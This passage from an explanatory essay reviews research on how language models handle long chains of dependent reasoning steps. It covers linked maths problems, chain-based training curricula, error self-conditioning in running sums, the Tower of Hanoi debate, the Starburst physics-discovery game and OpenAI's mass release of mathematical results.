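Models wouldn't recognise seed problems that stayed private, and the links wouldn't have to change. But such problems are expensive to write, and joining a small set in new ways doesn't make the problems themselves new. Miner and colleagues calculate that 50 seeds can produce about 5.6 × 10^79 chains, but a model that had memorised the seeds would recognise every problem in every chain.

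A program can instead generate new problems for each test. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses a generator called iGSM, which builds elementary word problems from a network of quantities that depend on each other. The evaluator can set the number of operations, and the generator can produce more than 90 trillion kinds of solution before it varies names and numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16 and every value is a whole number from 0 to 22. An early mistake therefore can't show up later as a fraction or an absurdly large number, as it can in a chain of AIME problems.

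Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions of any length. The Qwen2.5 models became steadily less accurate as the number of steps increased, with no sign of memorised answers.

Generated steps are often very simple, so even a long test made of them may be easy. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models on chains of rules in which each conclusion leads to the next. Most models scored perfectly or nearly so up to 64 steps, and all five models without special reasoning training still scored perfectly at 128. The weakest small reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, got 70% right at 128 steps (95% confidence interval 48% to 86%). By the p^t formula, even 70% implies a step accuracy of about 99.7%. Dependence between steps therefore doesn't make a chain difficult by itself. In the maths chains, a model also has to work out what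 each problem requires and keep the problems apart.

### Training on chains

Chains can also be used as training data. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the kinds of responses that earned a reward more likely. *R-HORIZON* trained R1-7B this way on single problems and on chains, normally with a reward for a correct final answer.

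| Training data | One MATH500 problem | Eight linked | One AIME 2024 problem | Two linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 93.6% | 11.8% | 48.3% | 16.4% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% | 57.9% | 16.7% |
| Chains of two | 95.4% | 21.4% | 65.4% | 34.1% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 50.6% | 62.9% | 34.8% |

Training on single problems did not help with chains, but training on chains of four raised the score on eight linked MATH500 problems from 11.8% to 50.6%. Training on chains of two also improved the model's score on single problems from the 2024 AIME, by 7.5 points more than training on single problems did. On the 2025 AIME, that advantage was only 1.7 points, and training on chains of four scored 2.5 points lower than training on single problems. Each AIME exam has 30 problems, so these AIME differences amount to about two problems or fewer.

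The reward may have been too easy to earn, because the links left the published answers unchanged and a model could sometimes get the last answer right without solving the other problems. When the researchers instead required both answers in chains of two problems to be right, the score on eight linked problems rose from 21.4% to 26.8%.

Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B Instruct, a small model without long reasoning, on GSM8K chains with recalculated answers. They started with single problems and added one problem at a time, up to chains of five, with 200 steps at each length. The table compares this curriculum with the same amount of training on single problems. The last row shows the scores expected after the curriculum if errors were independent.

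| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| Expected after curriculum | 86.0% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 54.6% | 47.0% |

The order of training mattered. A model trained only on chains of five scored 1.5% on them afterwards, worse than before training. Motwani and colleagues explain that a model that almost never solves a long chain rarely earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. Shorter chains give it early successes, and each length prepares it for the next. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length if training uses only full-length chains, but only polynomially if training starts with short chains and gradually lengthens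 them.

The curriculum also improved scores on some other tasks:

| Task | Before | Single problems | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| MATH500 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| Propositional logic | 22.9% | 12.4% | 47.1% |
| LongBench-v2 (long documents) | 35.0% | 35.3% | 37.9% |

The AIME score doubled, but the gain was fewer than two problems out of 30. The improvement in logic is larger and harder to dismiss. Scores fell slightly on two tasks, from 3.7% to 2.6% on geometry and from 76.2% to 74.9% on a task based on the Game of Life.

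In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found larger gains on hard problems. They linked pairs of MATH problems so that the last problem kept its original answer, then trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on them. The 4B model scored 27.3% on the 2024 AIME after training on linked pairs, compared with 23.3% after training on the same number of single problems. A larger set of pairs raised the score to 30.5%, and a curriculum that went up to chains of three problems raised it to 37.9%.

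The 30B model gained the most from linked problems, scoring 25.2% after training on single problems and 47.7% after training on the same number of linked pairs. However, after single-problem training it scored lower than the 14B model, which reached 34.4%. Single-problem training may have gone badly for the 30B model, in which case the comparison exaggerates the benefit of linking problems.

The gains may also come from harder training data, whether or not the model learns anything specific to chains. As training continues, more of the problems become so easy that the model solves them on every attempt, and it learns nothing more from them. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues with a 4B model, this happened to about 75% of the training problems. Linking two easy problems makes them hard enough to be useful again. A fair test would compare training on chains with training on new single problems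 of the same difficulty.

### What quick improvement implies

After R1-7B trained on chains of four problems, its score on eight linked problems more than quadrupled, while its score on single MATH500 problems rose by only one point. If errors were independent, the single-problem scores would imply a score of about 59% on eight problems before training and 64% after. The model's actual score was 47 points below the expected score before training and about 14 points below it after. A lack of mathematical ability therefore can't have been the main reason for its low initial score.

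Much of the change seems to be in how the model managed its work. After training on chains, it wrote less about each problem, divided its tokens more sensibly and looked back at earlier problems more often. Yang and colleagues got a similar result. Training on groups of unrelated problems also raised scores without making their model much better at single problems.

Motwani and colleagues instead argue that long chains require abilities that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values, and that their curriculum taught these abilities. They gave models 128 attempts at chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, and the model trained on the curriculum still solved more of them than the original model. If training had only made the original model's occasional successes more frequent, 128 attempts should have closed most of the gap.

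The two interpretations are compatible, because keeping track of values and dividing effort well are useful abilities even if a model can learn them quickly. They also seem to matter outside artificial chains. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) splits ordinary maths problems into intermediate steps and tests each step separately. For every model, the most common failure was solving every step alone but not the whole problem, even when given a plan and the intermediate answers. This failure accounted for 33% to 48% of the problems and their steps, depending on the model.

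Quick improvement is a bigger problem for comparisons between models. If one developer has trained its model on linked problems and another hasn't, the first model may score much higher on chains even if the two are equally good at mathematics. Outsiders usually can't check what a model was trained on. Hosseini and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Gemma 2 27B on ordinary GSM8K problems. Its scores on single problems and linked pairs both rose at first, but between 100 and 400 training steps its score on pairs fell while its score on single problems kept rising. An evaluator can reduce this risk by using several kinds of link, including some new ones, because a model that has only learned one format should do worse on the others.

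## Planning a solution and carrying it out

A model can fail on a long problem because it chose the wrong steps or because it made a mistake in doing the right ones. Sinha and colleagues divide the work on a long task into three parts:

- Planning. Deciding which steps to take and in what order.
- Execution. Carrying out those steps.
- Knowledge. Having the information that each step needs, including how to do that kind of step.

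A wrong final answer doesn't show whether the plan or its execution failed. In the pencil problem, a model that plans to add the 29 pencils instead of subtracting them gets 339 cents. A model with the right plan that miscalculates 14 × 6 as 74 gets 135 cents. Similarly, an agent's failure at a task doesn't show which part went wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) separates failures in which an agent breaks its goal into the wrong parts from failures in which it has a suitable plan but takes a wrong action, such as running a command with a syntax error.

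An evaluator can test execution on its own by putting the plan and the necessary knowledge in the prompt. If the model still fails, the likely cause is an error in carrying out the plan.

### A running sum

In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, the model receives both a plan and the knowledge needed to carry it out. The plan is a list of words, and the knowledge is a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The model only has to look up each word's number and add it to the total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total goes from 0 to 88 to 57.

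In the first experiment, seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and had to give the new total without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which corresponds to an average step accuracy of about 95%. Larger models lasted longer in both families. Extra knowledge can't explain this, because the prompt supplied everything the task required.

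The researchers also tested the parts of each step separately. Models could look up words or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs. When they were given the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. So the main difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing something else. Writing such values down may help. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up with the same Qwen3 models, a counter that the model wrote out at every step stayed correct, unlike an unwritten count in an earlier experiment by other researchers.

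### How mistakes cause more mistakes

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Either the growing context or the model's own earlier mistakes could cause this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Length alone lowered the smaller models' accuracy somewhat, but accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. This further drop is the evidence for self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and another mistake is likely after a history full of them.

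Larger models were more accurate over long tasks, but they were no better at handling earlier mistakes. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy dropped steadily as the researchers added errors to it.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of correct answers. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at the task rather than for continuing the text in the most likely way. The other is that the system deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn afresh, and its reasoning did not refer to its earlier answers.

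If the second explanation is right, the result may not carry over to a single long response, where the earlier reasoning isn't deleted and any mistakes in it stay in the context. A further experiment suggests caution, because when Gemma 3 models kept their written reasoning in the conversation, errors inserted into it still made later answers worse. But Gemma 3 isn't trained as a reasoning model, so it is still unknown whether reasoning models self-condition within one response.

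Asking models to check their work did not reliably help. Gemma 3 models prompted to verify the previous total in each turn did better at first, but collapsed sooner because the checks filled the context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting the older turns worked better for models without reasoning. Deleting them is safe in a running sum, where the last total contains everything the model needs, but not always in a linked chain.

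### How many steps fit in one response

In the single-turn version, Sinha and colleagues gave the model the whole list of words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the horizon formula to these lengths, which assumes a constant error rate and no corrections.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
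|---|---|---|
| Models without written reasoning | 6 or fewer | at least 1 in 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

The models without written reasoning included DeepSeek-V3, which couldn't manage even four steps. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100.

The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers used only 20 to 50 word lists for each leading model. With 20 lists, a score of 80% could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. GPT-5's real limit could therefore be anywhere from roughly 900 to 5,700 steps. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is too large to be due to chance, but the samples are too small to rank Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet. There appear to be no published results on this task for the leading models of late 2026.

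Models can do some steps without writing them down, so the number of tokens they write doesn't show how many steps they did. The reasoning models were limited to 32,000 tokens, which left GPT-5 fewer than 15 tokens for each lookup and addition. A model that wrote 100 tokens per step would have run out after 320 steps, however accurate it was. Sinha and colleagues say they made sure the limit was sufficient, but any fixed limit favours models that write less per step as the lists grow.

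A model's limit within one turn also doesn't predict how it will handle the same work spread over many turns. In another experiment, researchers varied the number of words per turn while keeping the total number of steps fixed. Qwen3-32B did worse and used more tokens with many short turns. Gemma 3 12B did best with very short or very long turns and failed badly in between. Neither format was easier for both models, so an evaluator has to test each format directly.

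### Steps that can be regrouped

Numbers can be added in any order, so GPT-5's 2,176 steps don't all have to be done one after another. A model could add 1,024 numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish after ten rounds. The test still measures reliability over many operations, because one mistake would make the total wrong.

Sinha and colleagues also raise the theoretical concern that a future model might learn to do the whole task without written reasoning. A language model applies a fixed number of layers of computation for each token it writes, and a network of fixed depth can in principle add a list of numbers.

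In a more sequential task, each word stands for a 2 × 2 matrix (a square of four numbers), and the model has to multiply the matrices together. The order matters because A × B usually differs from B × A. Computer scientists generally believe that a network of fixed depth can't compute such products for arbitrarily long lists. None of the models could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they did substantially better with it.

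Multiplying matrices isn't an ideal replacement for the sum, though. Each step takes eight multiplications and four additions, so failing at two matrices may only mean that the steps are too big to do without writing. The numbers also grow, which makes the arithmetic harder in later steps. In the example prompt, the first two matrices contain no number larger than 9, but their product contains −54. And although the matrices must stay in order, a model can still multiply the first pair and the second pair separately and then combine the results, which again takes ten rounds for 1,024 matrices.

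Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, used a task with small numbers throughout. The model starts with a value, multiplies it by one number, adds another, and repeats this with new numbers each time. They chose the numbers so that every value stays between −9 and 9. For example:

- Start with 2.
- Multiply by 3 and subtract 1 to get 5.
- Multiply by −1 and add 2 to get −3.
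- Multiply by 2 and add 4 to get −2.

Each line needs the value from the line before, so this is much closer to a true chain than a sum is. But a solver could still combine steps in advance. For example, the last two lines together multiply by −2 and add 8, which takes 5 straight to −2. Chains of varied maths problems are harder to shorten, because two unrelated problems seldom combine into one simple step.

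### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about planning and execution began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. Most of the argument concerned the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with n disks stacked in order of size on the first of three pegs. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

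The player has to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk once, and then move the n − 1 disks back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. Three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023, and fifteen need 32,767.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple asked models for the full list of moves and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon dropped close to zero. As the puzzles approached this size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models failed to develop general reasoning abilities and might be facing fundamental barriers.

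Commentators disagreed about what this meant. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in *Communications of the ACM*, treated the results as further evidence that reasoning models can't reason reliably beyond familiar cases. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the models were running out of output tokens.

### Running out of tokens

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. The table shows the resulting estimates for the full list of moves.

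| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the solution for 13 disks, however well it reasons. Twelve disks may also be too many, because Shojaee and colleagues told models to include the complete list of moves for any solution they considered while reasoning. A model that wrote the list once while reasoning and once in the answer would need almost 82,000 tokens. Even the 128,000-token limit of Anthropic's recent models is far too low for 15 disks. The revised version of the Apple paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

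But a shortage of tokens can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues that models choose to stop early. He cites a response that describes the pattern and then stops "to avoid making this too long". Scoring such a response as a failure of reasoning would be wrong.

The position of the first mistake helps to separate these cases, because a model that only stops early makes no wrong move before it stops. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came after about 40 to 50 of the 255 moves in the eight-disk puzzle and after about 100 of the 1,023 moves in the ten-disk puzzle, so these look like real mistakes.

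Two reruns support this. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for the puzzle and never ran out. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt the puzzle in short stages, with a new prompt for each, so no single response had to be long. It still failed at around eight disks, so a limit on the length of the answer can't be the cause. This isn't quite the same task, though, because the model had to work out from the position of the disks where it was in the solution.

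### Does a collapse mean that reasoning failed?

Accuracy on this puzzle should fall steeply as disks are added, even if the model reasons the same way at every size. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the model's accuracy on each move stays constant, each disk roughly squares its success rate. A success rate of 90% would fall to 81% with one more disk, then to 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks, where squaring that rate would give about 3%.

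This also weakens a later study. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% once the puzzles passed a certain size. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, so a sudden drop suggests that models match familiar patterns. However, the formula they give for success on the Tower of Hanoi, which assumes the same accuracy at every step, predicts a sudden drop for any model that isn't perfect.

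Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve. Constant step accuracy doesn't explain this difference, because it would put the first mistake at about the same place in both puzzles. The model evidently handled the larger puzzle differently.

Raju and Netrapalli propose a different error curve. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle and gave them a simple rule for choosing each move. For move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The last 1 is third from the right, so the model moves the third-smallest disk. The models still became much less accurate as the number of moves grew. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out relevant earlier tokens. In their theory, these errors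 add up until they are large enough to produce a wrong token.

Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, which measures the noise, and q, the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 and a task of length c, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 20, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 91% at length 20 and 40% at length 200. The new curve stays flat for longer and then drops more sharply. Raju and Netrapalli found that it fitted their results much better than a constant error rate did.

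A good fit doesn't prove the theory, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many gradual declines. The curve also completely failed to fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition until the researchers made the model follow a fixed method. Better support comes from an experiment in which they labelled every digit in a multiplication with its place value. With these labels, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them. This is consistent with the idea that the model had been picking out the wrong digits.

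### Supplying the method

Shojaee and colleagues had already tried supplying the plan by putting pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers took this as evidence that models struggle to follow logical steps. The result also fits Sinha and colleagues' interpretation that the models already knew the method but failed to execute it, in which case supplying it again would hardly help.

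Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping to answer the objection that the method was familiar. In this puzzle, n red and n blue checkers stand on either side of an empty space and have to change places by sliding and jumping. The pseudocode again made little difference. But it was only a procedure for trying every possible move and backing up when stuck, so the test doesn't isolate execution, because the model still had to search for the solution.

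Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and others did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could carry it out, because the computer that runs the program makes all 32,767 moves. The models could also have remembered the program, which is a standard textbook exercise.

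Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether execution is part of reasoning. Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing a series of valid steps from the start to the goal, so under their definition any mistake along the way is a failure of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues treat execution as separate from reasoning. The distinction may not matter to someone who wants to know whether a model can be trusted with a long calculation, but execution mistakes alone are not enough evidence that models only imitate reasoning.

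### Where the errors occur

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) measured the two kinds of error directly. They gave newer models, including GPT-5.2, an explicit strategy for each puzzle. The model had to write both its next move and the resulting position, which distinguished badly chosen moves from correct moves that it applied wrongly.

The main source of errors for OpenAI's o4-mini depended on the puzzle. In Checker Jumping, most mistakes came from applying the move. The model would pick the right checker but then omit one from a long row of identical red checkers, leaving the board one space too short. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, most mistakes were badly chosen moves. The prompt gave the strategy, so these were errors in choosing a move by a given rule, not failures to invent a plan or slips in arithmetic or copying. Such choices fall somewhere between planning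 and execution, so the distinction is less tidy than Sinha and colleagues' definitions suggest.

The errors in Checker Jumping were also very uneven, in ways that an average step accuracy would not show. When Pushkin and Abbé requested one move at a time, the models made almost no errors on most positions but failed more than half the time on a few. The hard positions differed between models, so they weren't simply the hardest parts of the puzzle. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when it started from that position, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

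Uneven errors also explain why a method that solved the Tower of Hanoi doesn't work on every puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error-free solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system called the model separately for each move and took a vote among several answers. Voting removes scattered mistakes, but on a hard step in Checker Jumping the wrong answer often wins the vote. The million-step result shows that models can make each move reliably with enough help, but it is little evidence of how many moves a model could make in a single response.

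River Crossing, another of the Apple puzzles, shows more clearly that a puzzle's difficulty is different from the length of its solution. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the original study had counted unsolvable cases as model failures. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases, but noted that models mostly failed starting at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

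Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on puzzles that have a solution. With a boat for four, the model reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs, which can take around 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solution is much shorter but very few sequences of moves work. The long puzzle mainly requires repeating a simple pattern without error, while the short one requires finding the right sequence.

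## Discovery problems set in one prompt

River Crossing is hard because the solver has to find the right moves, not because there are many of them. Discovery problems are hard in the same way, on a larger scale. The prompt gives a set of observations and asks for the rule behind them, and the solver has to work out for itself which series of inferences leads there. Each inference narrows the possibilities for the next, so the steps depend on each other without being artificially linked.

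### How one inference limits the next

Suppose an observer records how high some objects stand above the horizon, but can't tell the objects apart.

| Night | Sightings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10°, 40° |
| 2 | 20°, 35° |
| 3 | 30° |
| 4 | 25°, 40° |

Perhaps one object rises 10° a night while another sinks 5° a night, and they pass each other on the third night without any effect. Or they may have collided that night and swapped speeds, so that the first object rises to 30° and then sinks to 25°, while the second sinks to 30° and then rises to 40°. To find out whether objects in this sky affect each other, the observer first has to know which sightings belong to the same object. A fifth night wouldn't help, because the sightings would be at 20° and 50° either way. If one object were red, recording its colour would settle the question, and the observer could go on to study other collisions.

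An evaluator can calculate an expected score for a composed chain, such as those in *R-HORIZON*, from the model's results on the separate problems. There is no such baseline for a discovery problem, because it has no fixed list of steps and two solvers may take quite different routes to the same law. Discovery problems are also hard to lengthen without changing their difficulty.

A model can't solve a new discovery problem by recognising a published question or recalling a missing number. Mistakes are also easier to notice than in a composed chain, because a wrong law will usually fail to fit some of the observations. In a composed chain, later steps often don't reveal an early wrong answer, so the model has less reason to go back and look for it.

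### The Starburst game

*Starburst* (Lenthall-Cleary, 2026) describes a game of this kind. The player observes the sky of a simple fictional universe and has to work out its physical laws. Chapin Lenthall-Cleary designed it in 2024 as an intelligence test for people and began trying it on language models late that year. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* (Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault) says players need almost no background in maths or physics.

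The game has 20 stages, called eras. Instruments improve in later eras, which makes the laws easier to find, so a player who solves the game in an earlier era has done better. Before era 10, the player mostly gets lists of the slopes above the horizon at which objects appeared. The lists leave out some objects and don't show which sightings are of the same object. From era 10 on, the player has a full map and a catalogue that identifies every object. In the example above, the catalogue would show at once whether the objects had passed each other or collided.

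The game originally had 13 eras. Models from late 2024 couldn't solve it even in the last era, so Lenthall-Cleary added seven easier ones, ending with era 20, which almost anyone can solve.

The eras work like a series of hints, because each new instrument supplies something the player would otherwise have to infer. This partly makes up for the lack of separate steps. If a model succeeds in era 10 but fails in era 9, it can probably find the laws from complete records but has trouble reconstructing those records from scattered sightings.

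### One era per prompt

A person playing Starburst must repeatedly decide whether to propose a solution or wait for more data. In era 9 and earlier, the player also makes choices such as where to point a telescope. A model could fail by guessing too soon or getting lost in early data it couldn't use.

Lenthall-Cleary removed these difficulties by putting the data from one era in a single prompt and asking for the laws. A model's score was the earliest era in which it succeeded. The aim was to test only the reasoning, and Lenthall-Cleary acknowledges that this arguably gave models an unfair advantage over people.

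The scoring adds to that advantage, because a model gets a fresh attempt at each era and only its best result counts. If the attempts were independent, a model with a one-in-five chance in each of five eras would solve at least one about two-thirds of the time. A person can play only once, since they can't forget the laws afterwards. But a person brings notes and half-formed ideas from earlier eras, while the model started each prompt without any.

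| Model or player | Earliest era solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 18 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 17 |
| o1 | 16, occasionally |
| o3-mini | 16, more reliably |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 or earlier |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 |
| First human player | 6 |
| Second human player | 5 |

Lenthall-Cleary calls the boundary between eras 16 and 15 the "reasoning threshold". The physics in era 17 is so simple that the models' training data presumably describes it. Lenthall-Cleary suspected that a model could solve the game from era 16 on by recognising a familiar pattern. In era 15 and earlier, the player must also work out a law of interaction that is very unlikely to appear in any training data.

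Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault chose this threshold before any model had crossed it, so they couldn't adjust it to suit the results. In February 2025, Lenthall-Cleary predicted with low confidence that o3 and its contemporaries would not cross it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March, crossed it. The first Anthropic model to do so was Claude Opus 4.5, in November. Still, the threshold rests on one designer's judgement of what models could have learned from their training data.

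Difficulty also rises unevenly from era to era. Lenthall-Cleary did little testing when designing the game, and the steepest increase comes between eras 10 and 9, where the player loses the map and catalogue. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the game about as early in era 10 as a player can without having mostly solved it beforehand. Several models could therefore reach era 10 and keep the same score while their reasoning continued to improve.

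In April 2026, Lenthall-Cleary thought this barrier would probably hold for a year or two. The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published Starburst scores, so era 10 may no longer be the limit.

### Letting the model decide

After Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, Lenthall-Cleary switched to an interactive version. The model gets five rounds of observations at a time, then either asks for five more or gives its solution. In this version, models at least as good as Opus 4.6 matched or beat their results with single-era prompts.

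Deciding when to answer therefore probably did not hold these models back. But the interactive version also lets a model collect data over several eras, which could make up for some bad decisions. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could put all the data an interactive model collected into one prompt for a second model, as Banatt and colleagues did with their number rules.

The result differs from the large losses that Laban and colleagues found in conversation. One likely reason is that Starburst explicitly offers a choice between asking for more data and answering. The interactive version is a fairer comparison with people, but it no longer tests single-turn reasoning.

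### Separating difficulty from length

Three people have played the full game under test conditions, taking 12, 14 and 48 hours. A model might fail at a game this long because it loses track of the data, even if it could make each inference. To check this, Lenthall-Cleary designed two shorter games with different laws, which take people about two hours and about four hours.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the top of the scale on the two-hour game. No model had done so on the four-hour game, including the more expensive Gemini Deep Think. Some models reached the top on neither game, even though METR had measured their time horizons at well over four hours. Lenthall-Cleary concludes that limited intelligence is holding the models back, though other limitations probably contribute.

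The comparison with time horizons is weaker than it looks. An agent with a six-hour horizon succeeds only about half the time on METR's six-hour tasks, so it could easily miss a top score on a four-hour puzzle of a different kind. Besides taking longer, the four-hour game may also require harder inferences than the two-hour game. A cleaner test would keep the same laws and change only the amount of data.

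Lenthall-Cleary noticed that models did better relative to people on the shorter games. This could mean that length matters, but Lenthall-Cleary suggests that short games may leave less room for the best solvers to stand out.

A related chemistry game takes people roughly two to six hours. The player mixes chemicals and observes the reactions, so it requires more decisions than Starburst. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on it but did not reach the top, so choosing experiments is evidently not a general obstacle for the model, at least in games that take people a few hours. Lenthall-Cleary has also built an engineering game that may take more than 50 hours. No person has finished it, and Lenthall-Cleary had not yet tried it on any model.

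### How much weight the scores can bear

There are too few human results to show where a model ranks among people. Both players with published scores are friends of Lenthall-Cleary, and one of them, Gaboriault, also collaborated on the research. Lenthall-Cleary describes Gaboriault's playthrough as competent but uninspired and the other player's as full of wild insights, yet they finished only one era apart. Two scores are not enough to tell whether this small gap reflects the players' ability, the spacing of the eras or luck. No data supports Lenthall-Cleary's guess that the best human solvers would finish early in era 4. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault argue that every benchmark should report a spread of human scores, and say they have little data because the game takes so long to play.

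The test is also small and private. Starburst's designers ran the models themselves, and anyone else who wants to play it has to ask for a copy. No outside group appears to have published a replication.

A small leak can spoil a discovery problem. One sentence about the laws of Starburst's universe could spoil the whole game, while a leak from a set of 500 maths problems might spoil only a few of them. A commenter on Lenthall-Cleary's post, abstractapplic, objected that it gave away a key part of the solution where models could find it. Lenthall-Cleary removed those details but doubted that they had done much harm, partly because models do no worse than expected on similar games that have never been public. That is a reasonable check, but the other games differ in length and difficulty, so a moderate benefit from the leak would be hard to detect. A program that generated a new universe for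 each test would be safer.

### Four thousand open problems

Research mathematics also has naturally linked steps, since each part of a proof relies on the parts before it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model it describes only as an internal frontier model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

The model had attempted about 4,000 open problems, and the manuscripts present solutions or progress on 372 of them (9%). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

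Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find without a long argument. A general proof, by contrast, fails if any necessary step is wrong. One of the proofs is 62 pages long and concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, the question of whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions.

OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of its new math results from a single prompt each, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing power to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People were also more involved in February 2026, when OpenAI staff interacted with the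 models by hand while attempting the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026).

### Behind the single prompt

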